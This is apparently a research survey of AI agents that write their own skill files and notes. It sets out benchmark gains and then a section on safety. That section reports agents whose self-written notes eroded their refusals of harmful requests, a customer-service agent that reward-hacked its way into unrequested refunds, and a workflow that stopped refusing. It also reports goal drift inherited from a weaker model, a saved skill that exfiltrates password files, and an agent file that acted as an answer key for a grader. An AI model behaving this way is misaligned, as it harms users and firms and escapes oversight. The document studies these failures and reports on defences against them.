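Human-curated files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. On a task to identify river stations at risk of flooding, agents without a skill file improvised their statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. With a file that named the method the US Geological Survey uses, the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, and gave the function calls for it, they passed 68.5% of the time.

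The average gain is probably higher than a typical firm would see, because Li and colleagues took their files from the top quarter by quality and rejected tasks on which skill files made no measurable difference. Even so, the pass rate fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. In the traces, some files prescribed a more elaborate method than the task needed, or replaced an approach that the model would have handled better by itself.

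Short files also did better than exhaustive ones. Tasks with one to three skill files gained 18 to 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10. The five tasks with the longest documentation gained 0.7. These results seem to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who argue that models benefit from long, detailed notes, but length may not be the cause because the tasks and files also differed. An ACE playbook also comes from work in the same environment, so more of it is likely to be relevant.

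Li and colleagues then tested whether agents could write their own skill files. In one session, an agent under instructions not to solve the task read it and wrote skill files for it. In a fresh session, an agent then attempted the task with only those files. The table gives pass rates in per cent.

| Skill files | Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | Codex (GPT-5.5) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
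| None | 43.0 | 46.8 | 36.0 |
| Written beforehand by the agent | 34.9 (−8.1) | 35.5 (−11.3) | 24.5 (−11.5) |
| Human-curated | 61.2 (+18.2) | 66.5 (+19.7) | 60.8 (+24.8) |

A few runs are missing from the middle row, but they could account for at most three points of any loss. Li and colleagues found three causes by reading a small number of traces, mostly from tasks where the conditions differed sharply.

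The first was that agents often didn't use the files. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI traces checked, the agent never listed, opened or mentioned the files.

Writing the files also interfered with solving the tasks. With Claude Code, both sessions shared one workspace and one run. In a task that involved converting a 3D model, the writing session produced a correct conversion while exploring, but saved it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The run ended before the agent had delivered anything.

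The last cause was mistakes that the agent stated confidently. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the agent wrote as a "critical gotcha" that the measurements were in millimetres, and included a script that converted them. In both attempts, the solving session ran the script without checking it and got a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-curated file included a warning against that assumption.

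A file that the agent never opens shouldn't change its score, so unread files can't explain the 11-point drop on Codex and Gemini CLI. Something else in the set-up may have lowered the scores. The millimetre example is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainers changed the grader ten days after the runs to accept the millimetre reading as well.

The clearest success was on a web page repair task, which Claude Code passed with its own file and failed with the curated one. Its own file listed the faulty components and every identifier that the grader checks. This made it an answer key for that one page, so the result doesn't support writing files in advance either.

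### Files written after the work

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, started from completed attempts instead. For each task, they collected traces of successful and failed attempts and had a model condense five of them into a skill file. They varied how many of the five were successes, then ran the agent on the same tasks with the file. The table gives the percentage success rates for the lowest and highest numbers of successful traces. Terminal-Bench is a set of command-line tasks.

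| Agent and benchmark | No skill file | File from five successes | File from five failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4 | 75.5 | 51.6 |
| Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8 | 72.5 | 45.0 |
| Codex, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 53.9 | 74.5 | 43.0 |
| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50.0 | 79.2 | 47.7 |
| Gemini CLI, SkillsBench | 47.6 | 74.3 | 41.0 |
| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 56.2 | 66.9 | 46.2 |

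In tests with GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, files from successful runs raised scores in all six comparisons, by about 21 points on average, while files from failed runs lowered them in all six, by about 7 points on average.

Models also wrote better files when they knew which runs had succeeded. Gemini CLI scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 with a file written from three successful and two failed runs whose traces were labelled as such. Without the labels, it scored 40.0%, which was 10 points lower than with no file. When all five runs had succeeded, removing the labels made little difference.

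Jiang and colleagues also tried a short plan based only on the task's instructions, which is close to what agents had to do in SkillsBench. On the 26 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, Gemini CLI scored 47.7% with the plan, 79.2% with the skill file and 50.0% with neither, so the plan made almost no difference.

A model compared traces of the same task with and without a skill file to identify what the files changed. In 65.7% of cases, the file's main contribution was a dependable procedure, such as the order of the steps or a check to run at the end. It was a fact that the agent lacked in only 4.5% of cases. Failures caused by a badly prepared working environment fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%. But in 10.0% of the runs with a skill file, the agent ignored the file's guidance or applied it where it didn't fit.

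Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested MUSE-Autoskill, a ByteDance system that creates, checks and revises its own skill files, in a paper of the same name. They used GPT-5.5 and 75 SkillsBench tasks. Each agent first attempted a task without help. If the attempt left a usable trace, the agent turned it into a skill file and tried the same task five more times. Tasks for which the agent made no skill file scored zero.

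| Agent (all with GPT-5.5) | No skill files | Files written after an attempt | Human-written files |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-Autoskill | 46.95 | 53.42 | 59.67 |
| Codex | 44.80 | 47.52 | 57.58 |
| Claude Code | 42.43 | 44.27 | 56.15 |

MUSE-Autoskill produced files for 47 of the tasks. On those tasks, its score rose from 74.9% without files to 85.2% with them, compared with 81.2% with human-written files. The published averages imply that it scored almost nothing on the other 28 tasks without files, so it seems to have needed at least some success on a task to get a "usable" trace. With human-written files, it scored about 24% on those 28. Its own files therefore made it more reliable on tasks it could already do at least some of the time, while the human-written files also let it do new ones.

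The effect on token use varied between agents. On the tasks with files, MUSE-Autoskill's typical token use fell from 579,000 to 499,000 per run, and it took about 60% as long. Codex also finished sooner, but its token use nearly tripled, from 325,000 to 922,000. A firm that measures only success or speed could miss such an increase.

When a fourth agent, Hermes, used the files written by MUSE-Autoskill, its score rose from 37.2% to 51.9%. With Codex's files, its score barely changed, at 37.0%. Lin and colleagues developed MUSE-Autoskill, so an independent replication would be useful.

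### Zep's results, cell by cell

*Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most detailed results. It describes Zep Agent Skills, a service that turns records of agents' work into skill files. All six authors work at Zep, which sells the service.

The service uses an attempt as evidence for a new procedure only if something other than the agent, such as a test program or an authorised person, has confirmed that the attempt succeeded. One model role proposes a file, and another checks each claim in it against the recorded events. Code then verifies the citations, and scanners look for customer data and planted instructions. By default, a file that passes these checks goes into use without human review.

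In the main experiments, a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempted every task first. Zep compiled skill files from Opus's confirmed successes, and three cheaper models then did the same tasks with and without the files. Scores were higher with the files in all 26 combinations of model, reasoning effort and benchmark, by 4.5 to 18.8 points.

The table gives the gain in points for each cell. For AppWorld, the figures in brackets are how many of the 441 paired attempts the files turned from failure to success, and how many from success to failure. For EnterpriseOps-Gym, a set of office tasks under written policies, they are how many of the 625 tasks had better results and how many had worse. Chalef and colleagues don't give these counts for the banking benchmark.

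| Model and effort | Banking | AppWorld | EnterpriseOps-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, low | +8.5 | +18.8 (108 / 25) | +10.2 (154 / 43) |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium | +5.9 | +7.7 (42 / 8) | +9.8 (144 / 42) |
| GPT-6 Luna, max | +5.2 | +5.2 (26 / 3) | +9.1 (134 / 37) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low | +9.8 | +6.8 (41 / 11) | +11.4 (149 / 47) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, medium | +15.5 | +5.4 (27 / 3) | +10.1 (144 / 48) |
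| Claude Haiku 5.5, max | +8.5 | +5.2 (23 / 0) | +11.4 (137 / 33) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, low | +8.8 | +4.5 (21 / 1) | +8.5 (156 / 70) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | – | +5.7 (28 / 3) | +8.6 (153 / 61) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, max | +6.4 | +5.0 (24 / 2) | +8.4 (146 / 56) |

Four of the eight banking results and eight of the nine AppWorld results are statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The pattern is too consistent to be luck, but the averages don't show that a fair number of tasks got worse. With DeepSeek on EnterpriseOps-Gym, about one task got worse for every two or three that improved. Some of these changes are random variation between runs.

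At least one loss came from the text of a skill file. One version of an AppWorld task concerned songs the user had "liked and downloaded", and another concerned songs the user had "liked or downloaded". Zep's compiler kept only one rule for both, and two of the nine AppWorld cells did worse on that scenario with the files. An average gain would not help a customer whose case falls under the missing rule.

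The gain came mostly from tasks that Opus 5.5 had solved. On the banking benchmark, scores rose 17.0 points on tasks that it had passed in all four attempts, compared with 0.6 points on tasks that it had never passed. Part of the gain may come from tool names in the skill files rather than from a better procedure, because some of the bank's tools have names with random digits that an agent must otherwise look up.

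Chalef and colleagues state that the main experiments test repetition of known tasks, not transfer to new ones. Repetition is still useful, since a firm could pay for an expensive model to do a task once and a cheap one to repeat it.

In one smaller experiment, the small model Qwen3-8B played household games in a text-based simulation, and Zep compiled skill files from its runs. With these files, the model's success rate on the same six types of game in new rooms rose from 42.8% to 75.4%. When the prompt already included a worked example of the right type of game, it rose from 74.6% to 82.8%. The files helped most where the model had lacked the procedure. Success at heating an object and putting it away rose from 4% to 65%, while success at games with two objects did not improve.

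### Does verified success explain the difference?

Procedures may help when an agent distils them from work that succeeded, and often hurt when it writes them in advance from its own beliefs. This explanation would account for most of these results, and the table shows how well the experiments fit it.

| Source of the skill file | Outside evidence of success | Test tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
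| Agent that had only read the task (Li and colleagues) | None | Same | −8.1 to −11.5 |
| Plan from the instructions (Jiang and colleagues) | None | Same | −2.3 |
| Five failed runs (Jiang and colleagues) | Known failures | Same | −2.3 to −10.9 |
| Five successful runs (Jiang and colleagues) | Yes | Same | +10.8 to +29.2 |
| "Usable" runs (Lin and colleagues) | Unclear | Same | +1.8 to +6.5 |
| A stronger model's runs (Chalef and colleagues) | Yes | Same | +4.5 to +18.8 |
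| The small model's own runs (Chalef and colleagues) | Yes | New, of the same types | +8.2 and +32.6 |

The best support comes from Jiang and colleagues, because they changed only the runs used to write the file and kept the agent, the tasks and the file format the same. Their results also show that writing the file after the work isn't enough, since files written after failed runs hurt performance. ACE's loss on FiNER fits this, because the agent had experience but no way to tell whether its answers were right.

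The evidence against writing guidance in advance is weaker. Of these experiments, only SkillsBench showed large losses from it, and its set-up had problems, such as files that the agent never opened. The plan that Jiang and colleagues tested scored 2.3 points lower, a difference of three runs out of 130 that could easily be chance. Writing from the instructions alone seems not to help, but it may do little harm if it doesn't interfere with the task.

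Two teams tested Codex with GPT-5.5 on largely the same benchmark, which allows a near-direct comparison between files written before an attempt and files written after one. Its score fell 11.3 points with files written before and rose 2.7 points with files written after. But the teams used different numbers of tasks, scored them differently, and made the files available to the agent in different ways. The 2.7-point gain is also small enough that it might not appear if the test were repeated.

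A more serious limitation is that most of the positive results come from agents repeating the same tasks their files were based on. A file written from five successful attempts at one job can contain the solution to that job, much like the web-page file in SkillsBench. That may be what a firm wants for a monthly sales report. Customer emails differ a little from case to case, so the household games are more relevant to them, but those games involved one small model and only six types of task. Zep also ran an earlier test on 152 office tasks that had not been used to write the files. Four cells in that test showed clear gains of 3.9 to 5.3 points, and the others were compatible with no effect.

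None of these experiments made the comparison that would settle most of the question, which is to have one agent write files before the work, after unchecked work, and after confirmed success, and then test all three sets on new tasks.

An accurate skill file can also fail to help. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026) wrote three general skill files for a bank's customer-service agent and tested them with five models. Averaged over all conditions, the files did not improve task success. When the agent already had exactly the right policy documents, it did slightly worse with the files. Of the tasks that it completed either only with the files or only without them, 42.4% were completed with the files. When it had to find the documents through an imperfect search, that figure was 62.7%. Lim and colleagues conclude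 that a skill file helps when it makes up for information the agent is missing.

The 97 banking tasks in this study appear to be the same ones Zep used. In Zep's experiment, files from successful runs added 5 to 16 points. Those files described the particular tasks and included the names of hidden tools, which an agent would otherwise have had to find. General advice about serving bank customers gave the models much less new information.

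## Experiments on safety and goals as self-written text accumulates

Most experiments on notes and skill files measure whether the agent completes more tasks. Few of them check whether it still refuses harmful requests or keeps to its original goal, and both can get worse while task scores go up. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, called this "misevolution", meaning that an agent changes itself in an unintended direction and does harm as a result. They found it in agents that saved notes and in systems that rearranged their own workflow. (They also found that models retrained on their own output became steadily less safe, but retraining changes a model's weights, not its instructions.)

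### Fewer refusals after ordinary work

In one experiment, Shao and colleagues used a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model from 2025. The agent spent three rounds repairing faults in real software and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with the strategies in its prompt. It refused 54.4% of the requests, down from 99.4% before it had any strategies. It fulfilled 20.6%, up from 0.6%, and apparently tried and failed on the remaining quarter.

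The strategies came from ordinary repair work, and the model's weights had not changed. But the experiment tested one agent with one model, and the strategies also made the prompt longer, which alone might have made the model less cautious.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested that possibility in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (April 2026). Their agents did harmless tasks on websites, saved lessons from them, and then received harmful tasks. For comparison, the researchers replaced the lessons with an equal length of extra detail in the system instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful web tasks the agents carried out.

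| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Other text of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra length made little difference, so the content of the notes must be the cause. The same five models also became less safe on simulated household tasks, by 3 to 9 points. Unsafe behaviour rose early in the runs and never returned to its starting level, and in longer runs it was still rising after 800 steps. Retrieving more notes at a time also increased unsafe behaviour, although each note was harmless.

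Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the notes containing no examples of stopping, since a lesson from a completed task describes how to proceed and finish. Most of the cases they read that had flipped from safe to unsafe involved either a generic procedure, such as opening something and placing an object inside, or a step that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame.

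Some of the increase occurred because the notes made the agent more competent, not more willing to do harm, though the harm is just as real. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the household tasks, 39% of the flips happened because the notes helped the model write its commands in a valid format. It had attempted those harmful tasks before and failed on the formatting.

### How satisfied customers become a refund policy

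Notes can also change how an agent handles ordinary requests. Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that learns to offer refunds nobody has asked for. The details below are invented to show how this can happen step by step.

1. A customer's kettle arrives broken. The agent refunds the price, and the customer rates the conversation five out of five. The agent stores what it did and the rating.
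2. Another customer asks for a refund after the deadline. The agent explains the policy and gets two out of five, which it also stores.
3. After a few weeks, most of the top-rated records involve a refund.
4. A customer writes that a parcel is two days late and asks where it is. The harness looks for similar past conversations and puts them in the prompt, where the refunds have fives beside them and the explanations have twos.
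5. The model follows the pattern and offers a refund. The customer, who only wanted a tracking number, is delighted and gives a five. That record joins the others and makes the next unrequested refund more likely.

The records are all accurate, and the first refund was the right decision, but the records leave out why that customer was owed the money, and the ratings don't reflect what the refunds cost the firm. The result is reward hacking without any retraining. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, October 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, makes the general point that success in one case is evidence that a lesson was useful there, but does not justify applying it more widely.

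Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance to see how often models follow such a record. Each case had a history of actions and feedback, followed by a new request for which the action that had worked before was wrong. In one medical case, a user who had been shot got reassurance and a suggestion to breathe deeply. Several leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had worked before, against the interests of the user or the firm, in more than 60% of cases. GPT-5 did so least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often. Without the histories, none of the seven models tested gave an unsafe answer.

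The zero shows that the histories caused the failures. But the researchers wrote those histories to mislead, so the 60% is an estimate of how often a model follows a misleading record, not how often a real customer-service desk would produce one. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might do better.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of bad notes from that of biased ratings. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered questions about subjects such as health and money, using notes that mixed sound and misleading advice. Each case had three rounds, and the model's own answers were added to the notes after each round. In half the experiments, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and marked down cautious answers.

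In the first round, 76% of answers were unsafe with or without the ratings. By the third round, the average was 75% without ratings and 86% with them (both calculated from the published scores). Three of the models also answered the questions without any notes, which lowered their first-round unsafe rates by 35 to 42 points. So the misleading notes caused most of the increase in unsafe answers in the first round, and the biased ratings added about ten points by the third.

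Xie and colleagues also tested tasks in which the agent used tools such as email. The evidence against notes is much weaker for these tasks, because the two models they ran without notes did about as badly as they had with them. Something else must explain most of those failures.

### A collapse between two checks

Shao and colleagues also let a customer-service agent build up its own history over 100 rounds of simulated conversation. It ran on Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024. Every ten rounds, they gave it ten test requests and counted the unsafe answers.

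Safety held steady through the first 50 rounds but had collapsed by the check after round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between those two checks and received a high rating for it. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. Unlike in context collapse, the agent lost none of its notes, and a single new record was enough to cause the drop in safety.

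This agent would have passed a check at round 50, but the result would have been out of date within ten conversations. An assistant that answers 1,000 emails a day and is tested once a month could send nearly 30,000 replies under a bad rule before the next test. Testing after each change to the notes would find the problem sooner than testing on a fixed schedule, because changes to the notes cause the changes in behaviour.

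Small tests are also weak evidence of an agent's safety, even on the day of the test. At 95% confidence, an agent that answers all ten test requests safely could still have a true failure rate as high as 26%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 safe answers in a row.

This was a single run with an old model, so it shows that a sudden collapse can happen, not that it is typical. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, unsafe behaviour rose at the start instead. A firm therefore can't assume that the risky period comes early, or that an agent that has behaved well for weeks will keep behaving well.

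### A workflow that stopped refusing

Self-written changes to a system's steps can have the same effect. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that rearranges the steps of an AI system and keeps the arrangement with the best test scores. They ran it for 20 rounds on Python problems, starting from a system that wrote a single answer. In the highest-scoring arrangement, the model wrote three answers independently and a further step chose among them.

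The system went from refusing 36.3% of harmful coding requests to refusing 5.6%, and from fulfilling 54.4% to fulfilling 83.1%, even though the change looks harmless and a reviewer would probably approve it. The selection step tended to choose the most detailed answer. In one case, it chose a program that really communicated with an attacker's server over one that only simulated this by printing a message.

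Choosing among three attempts can account for much of the drop in refusals. Suppose each attempt refuses with probability 0.363 and the selection step always chooses an answer over a refusal. The system then refuses only if all three attempts do, which happens 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time if they are independent. Refusals of the same request probably aren't fully independent, but the result is close to the 5.6% observed. Any system that selects the best of several attempts has this weakness if its selection criteria ignore safety.

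### Goals inherited from a weaker agent

Goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its goal, can spread from one agent to another through the record of past work. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set the goal of maximising profit, but news reports and stakeholder messages then pressed the agent to invest in low-emission companies, which always meant giving up profit in the simulation.

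They measured drift at each step as:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

If the agent invests all its money, drift is the share in the wrong stocks. With 70% in profitable stocks and 30% in low-emission ones, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

Each newer model first managed the fund alone in ten runs of 30 steps. In another set of runs, it replaced the weaker GPT-4o-mini after that model had drifted, and continued for ten steps with GPT-4o-mini's messages as its history.

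| Model | Drift when working alone | After taking over from GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Zero, apart from minor fluctuations | Adopted the drift and generally increased it |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with reasoning on | Zero, apart from minor fluctuations | Usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it |
| GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 | Zero, apart from minor fluctuations | Returned to the goal consistently |

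A model can therefore pass a demanding test on its own and still fail when it takes over work from another model. A firm could easily create such a handover by using a cheap model for the early steps of a job and a better one for the rest.

In a harder version, the fund was supposed to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then return to maximising profit. GPT-4o-mini managed the fund for those 32 steps and the next ten, and then a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others recognised that profit was now the goal and invested new money accordingly, but they kept the old low-emission shares.

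Menon and colleagues also tested whether agents adapt when their instructions change during a job. After an agent had spent 15 steps maximising profit, they edited the system prompt to make reducing emissions the goal, and left the agent's history in place. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although Claude usually switched when its reasoning mode was on. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. A firm that corrects an approved prompt while an agent is working therefore can't assume the correction will take effect. Starting a new session without the old history seems safer.

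Inheritance depends a good deal on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent ordered patients by a simple rule, most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. Menon and colleagues think the fund task may be harder because it offers more choices and tools. The main handover test used the history of a single GPT-4o-mini run, and none of the models is newer than GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

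### Losing a goal and misapplying it

The models that bought the right new shares but kept the old ones had not forgotten their goal. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, August 2026) proposes the term "commitment drift" for cases where the goal has dropped out of what the agent is working from, and "binding drift" for cases where the agent still has the goal but connects it to the wrong thing. An email assistant that has to forward complaints from business customers to a manager would stop forwarding them under commitment drift, and would forward complaints from the wrong customers under binding drift.

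Losing a goal and misapplying it also require different remedies. If an agent loses its goal, the goal needs to be stored outside the model, where ordinary code can enforce it. If the agent misapplies its goal, the goal needs to appear next to the items it concerns, not thousands of words away.

Arjmandi's experiment offers only limited support for the distinction. In a puzzle game, removing the stored plan raised the agent's rate of abandoning it from 0 to 100%, while the rate of misapplied actions stayed at zero. But without the store, the agent never saw the plan it was scored against, so a high rate of abandonment was almost guaranteed. Misapplied actions couldn't appear in either condition, because code controlled which object each action affected. The result comes from three runs per condition on one game, and the agent didn't complete a level in any of the project's 52 runs. The two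 terms are still useful for describing what went wrong in a particular case.

### How the choice of score affects safety

A prompt optimiser can make a model less safe even without notes or a long history, because of what its grader measures. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (October 2025) had TextGrad rewrite the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." 50 times, with GPT-4.1 as both the writer and the model under test. All the training requests were harmful. The researchers varied only which quality the grader scored, then measured how many of 300 other harmful requests the model fulfilled.

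| Quality that the grader scored | Harmful requests fulfilled with the starting prompt | With the least safe of the rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness | 7% | 5% |
| Correctness | 8% | 27% |

When rewrites were scored on helpfulness, even the least safe one was slightly safer than the original. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this grader's helpfulness scores also reward harmlessness. After the first batch of requests, the optimiser added rules against fulfilling harmful ones, although its instructions mentioned only helpfulness. A correctness score gives no credit for refusing, so it did not reward the optimiser for keeping the model cautious. Tampered feedback can do considerably more damage than a poor choice of score.

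These are worst-case figures, because a firm's own training requests would include few harmful ones and it would use one finished prompt, not the least safe of 50. But most benchmarks for comparing prompt optimisers measure correctness or something close to it, and a prompt that gains ten points on one of them may also make the model less cautious. To find out, a firm has to test refusals separately, before and after rewriting the prompt.

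### What the mitigations achieved

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Shao and colleagues told the agent that the notes were for reference only and that it had to decide for itself. This restored a little over a quarter of the refusals the coding agent had lost. In the 40 constructed cases, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, still far above the rate without notes, which was zero. A similar sentence in the AFlow system's selection step raised the refusal rate from 5.6% to only 13.1%.

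Xie and colleagues gave agents a tool for correcting misleading notes before answering. It worked better than a safety instruction, but in the question-answering tests the agents could also search the web, which probably explains part of the gain. The tool depends on the model's ability to identify what is wrong in the notes, and most models got worse at this over successive rounds.

Another approach is to store examples of refusals in the agent's notes alongside the records of completed work. In experiments by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, this largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour, even when the notes also included harmful tasks that the agent had carried out. But the agent completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had become too ready to refuse.

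The best results so far come from checking skill files both when the agent writes them and when it retrieves them. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (August 2026), Mao, Zhao and colleagues first showed how widespread the safety problem is. They tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for writing skills, all running on the model MiniMax-M2.7. Each agent worked through 18 tasks, half of them malicious, and then did three harmless tasks in a new session that kept only the skill files.

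All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 of them then did harm in the new session. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends local settings files to a team address, and to save this as the standard procedure. These files often contain passwords. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts on a new copy of the project. The agent follows the saved skill and sends the settings files to the outside address, which it would not have done without the skill.

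Their remedy, SafeEvolve, works in four steps:

1. When the agent writes a skill, a model estimates its risk and marks the unsafe passages.
2. Another model may delete those passages or narrow a rule that is too general, but it may not add text.
3. When a later task needs a skill, the system ranks the candidates by their past usefulness and their risk.
4. If tasks that used a skill repeatedly end in harm, the system retires the skill.

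On OpenClaw, one of the four agents, the defence cut harm in the new session from 21.3% of tasks to 4.0%. It also made the agent less successful at the harmless work in that session, because some deletions removed steps the agent still needed. A variant that tests each repaired skill on harmless tasks before accepting it cut harm by 16.0 percentage points and kept success within 1.3 points of the unprotected system. Mao and colleagues designed both the defence and the benchmark, so an outside test would be valuable.

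The table compares the main results. The tests differ too much for a ranking, but none of these measures eliminated the problem.

| Mitigation | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "For reference only" instruction (Shao and colleagues) | Harmful coding requests refused (99.4% before notes) | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Safety instruction (Xie and colleagues) | Unsafe answers in round three, with biased ratings | 85.5% | 69.6% |
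| Correction tool and web search (Xie and colleagues) | Unsafe answers in round three, with biased ratings | 85.5% | 49.9% |
| Checks at writing and retrieval (Mao and colleagues) | Harm on harmless tasks in a new session | 21.3% | 4.0% |

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests a supervising agent as a way to reduce goal drift. At each step, the supervisor quickly estimates whether stepping in would change the outcome, and it reasons at length only if the estimate is high enough. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, an untrained supervisor raised scores by 1.84 points. After reinforcement learning, it raised them by 6.66 points, with about one intervention per task. In a team of five agents, the untrained supervisor made the results worse, while the trained one added 5.34 points, so adding a supervisor is not enough by itself.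 The drift in these tests was mild, such as an agent continuing to search for something it had already found, and none of the tests measured safety.

Most of this research is about keeping bad text out or stopping it from taking effect. According to Chen and colleagues, there is little evidence on repairing a system afterwards, because a typical test ends once a defence blocks the harmful action and doesn't check whether the cause is still there. Even if a firm finds and deletes the refund records, the agent may already have written a skill file based on them. It would then keep offering refunds until somebody finds that file too.

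## What has been observed in systems in use

Evidence of how people use these systems in practice, and of how often things go wrong, comes from usage data, incident reports and developers' accounts of their own work rather than from experiments. Almost all of it concerns programming, where agents first came into wide use.

### From prompts to loops

By mid-2026, some well-known developers said they had mostly stopped prompting coding agents themselves. *Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) quotes two of them. Peter Steinberger told other developers they should be "designing loops that prompt your agents", and Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, said, "My job is to write loops."

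*The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026) describes systems developers were building in which a machine takes a job from a queue, attempts it and stops. The harness then decides whether the job is finished. If it isn't, the harness may send the agent another message, start a fresh session or pass the job to another machine.

Steinberger and Cherny are enthusiasts, and Cherny's employer sells one of the products. Most users probably worked differently. In *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, most of them OpenAI employees or contractors, analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the week before 11 June 2026, 67.4% of users in outside organisations never had two tasks running at once, compared with 10.7% of OpenAI staff. Among OpenAI staff, 28.6% had five or more agents running at once at some point. These figures only roughly indicate how many people used loops,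 because a loop can also run one agent at a time.

### The parts of a loop

Osmani lists five parts, plus a memory:

- **Automations** start the work on a schedule, such as a search for new faults every morning.
- **Worktrees** are separate working copies of a project, so that two agents can't overwrite each other's files.
- **Skills** hold the project's conventions and procedures.
- **Connectors** let the agent use other tools, such as a database or the list of reported faults.
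- **Sub-agents** divide the work, so that one agent writes the code and another checks it.
- **The memory** is a file or task board that records what the agents have tried, what passed and what is left to do.

In Osmani's example, an automation runs each morning, reads the previous day's test failures and recent changes, and writes a list of jobs. For each job worth doing, one sub-agent drafts a fix and another reviews it. The loop then submits the fix as a pull request (a proposed change to the shared code) and leaves anything it can't handle for Osmani. The next morning's run starts from the updated record. Osmani designed the loop once, and since then the system has written much of the text that directs it, including the job list and the notes on earlier attempts.

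Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a post on how the Claude Code team works, defines loops as "agents repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met" and distinguishes four types.

| Type | What starts it | What stops it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | A person's prompt | The model judges that it has finished or needs more information | Add a "like" button, which the person then checks |
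| Goal-based | A person's prompt | A separate model confirms that the work meets the goal, or the loop reaches its limit | Raise a web page's performance score to 90, in at most five tries |
| Time-based | A set interval | The work is complete or the person cancels it | Check a pull request every five minutes and deal with reviewers' comments |
| Proactive | A schedule or an event, with nobody present | Each task stops at its goal, but the routine runs until someone turns it off | Every hour, find new fault reports in a chat channel, fix the faults and reply |

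With each type, the person hands over more, starting with the checking, then the decision to stop, then the decision to start, and finally the prompt itself. In the proactive example, the agent works partly from fault reports in a chat channel, so anyone who can post there can influence its instructions. Anthropic advises starting with the simplest type that will do the job.

### A loop that repairs unreliable tests

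Zarar (2026), in *Replacing prompts with loops*, gives a complete example from September 2026. Some of the automated tests in Zarar's project were flaky, meaning that they failed on one run and passed on the next with no change to the code. Zarar described the rules for a loop in a prompt, and an agent wrote the script that carries them out:

1. The script runs all the tests. If they pass, it adds one to a count of clean runs. If any fail, it resets the count to zero and runs the failed tests again.
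2. It saves the full logs to disk and extracts a digest of at most 64 kilobytes, with the names of the failed tests, the error messages and the relevant lines of code.
3. Claude receives the digest and edits the code or the tests.
4. Codex receives only the resulting change and a checklist of common mistakes in the programming language. It returns either "ok" or a list of problems, in a fixed format that the script can read.
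5. Claude applies the valid findings and Codex reviews the new version, for at most five rounds.
6. The script runs all the tests again. It stops after three clean runs in succession or 20 runs in total, and submits one pull request if the code has changed.

Claude may not submit changes itself or edit the script or the files that configure the test environment, so it can't, for example, raise the run limit or change the count of clean runs. Most of the loop's instructions are fixed. The system writes only the reviewer's list of problems, which becomes Claude's next set of instructions.

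The second model, Codex, caught at least one real mistake. Claude had changed how a test handled sending email, but the test's checks were then inside a function whose errors the main program catches and ignores, so a check could have failed without anyone noticing. The next version moved the checks to a place where failures would not be ignored.

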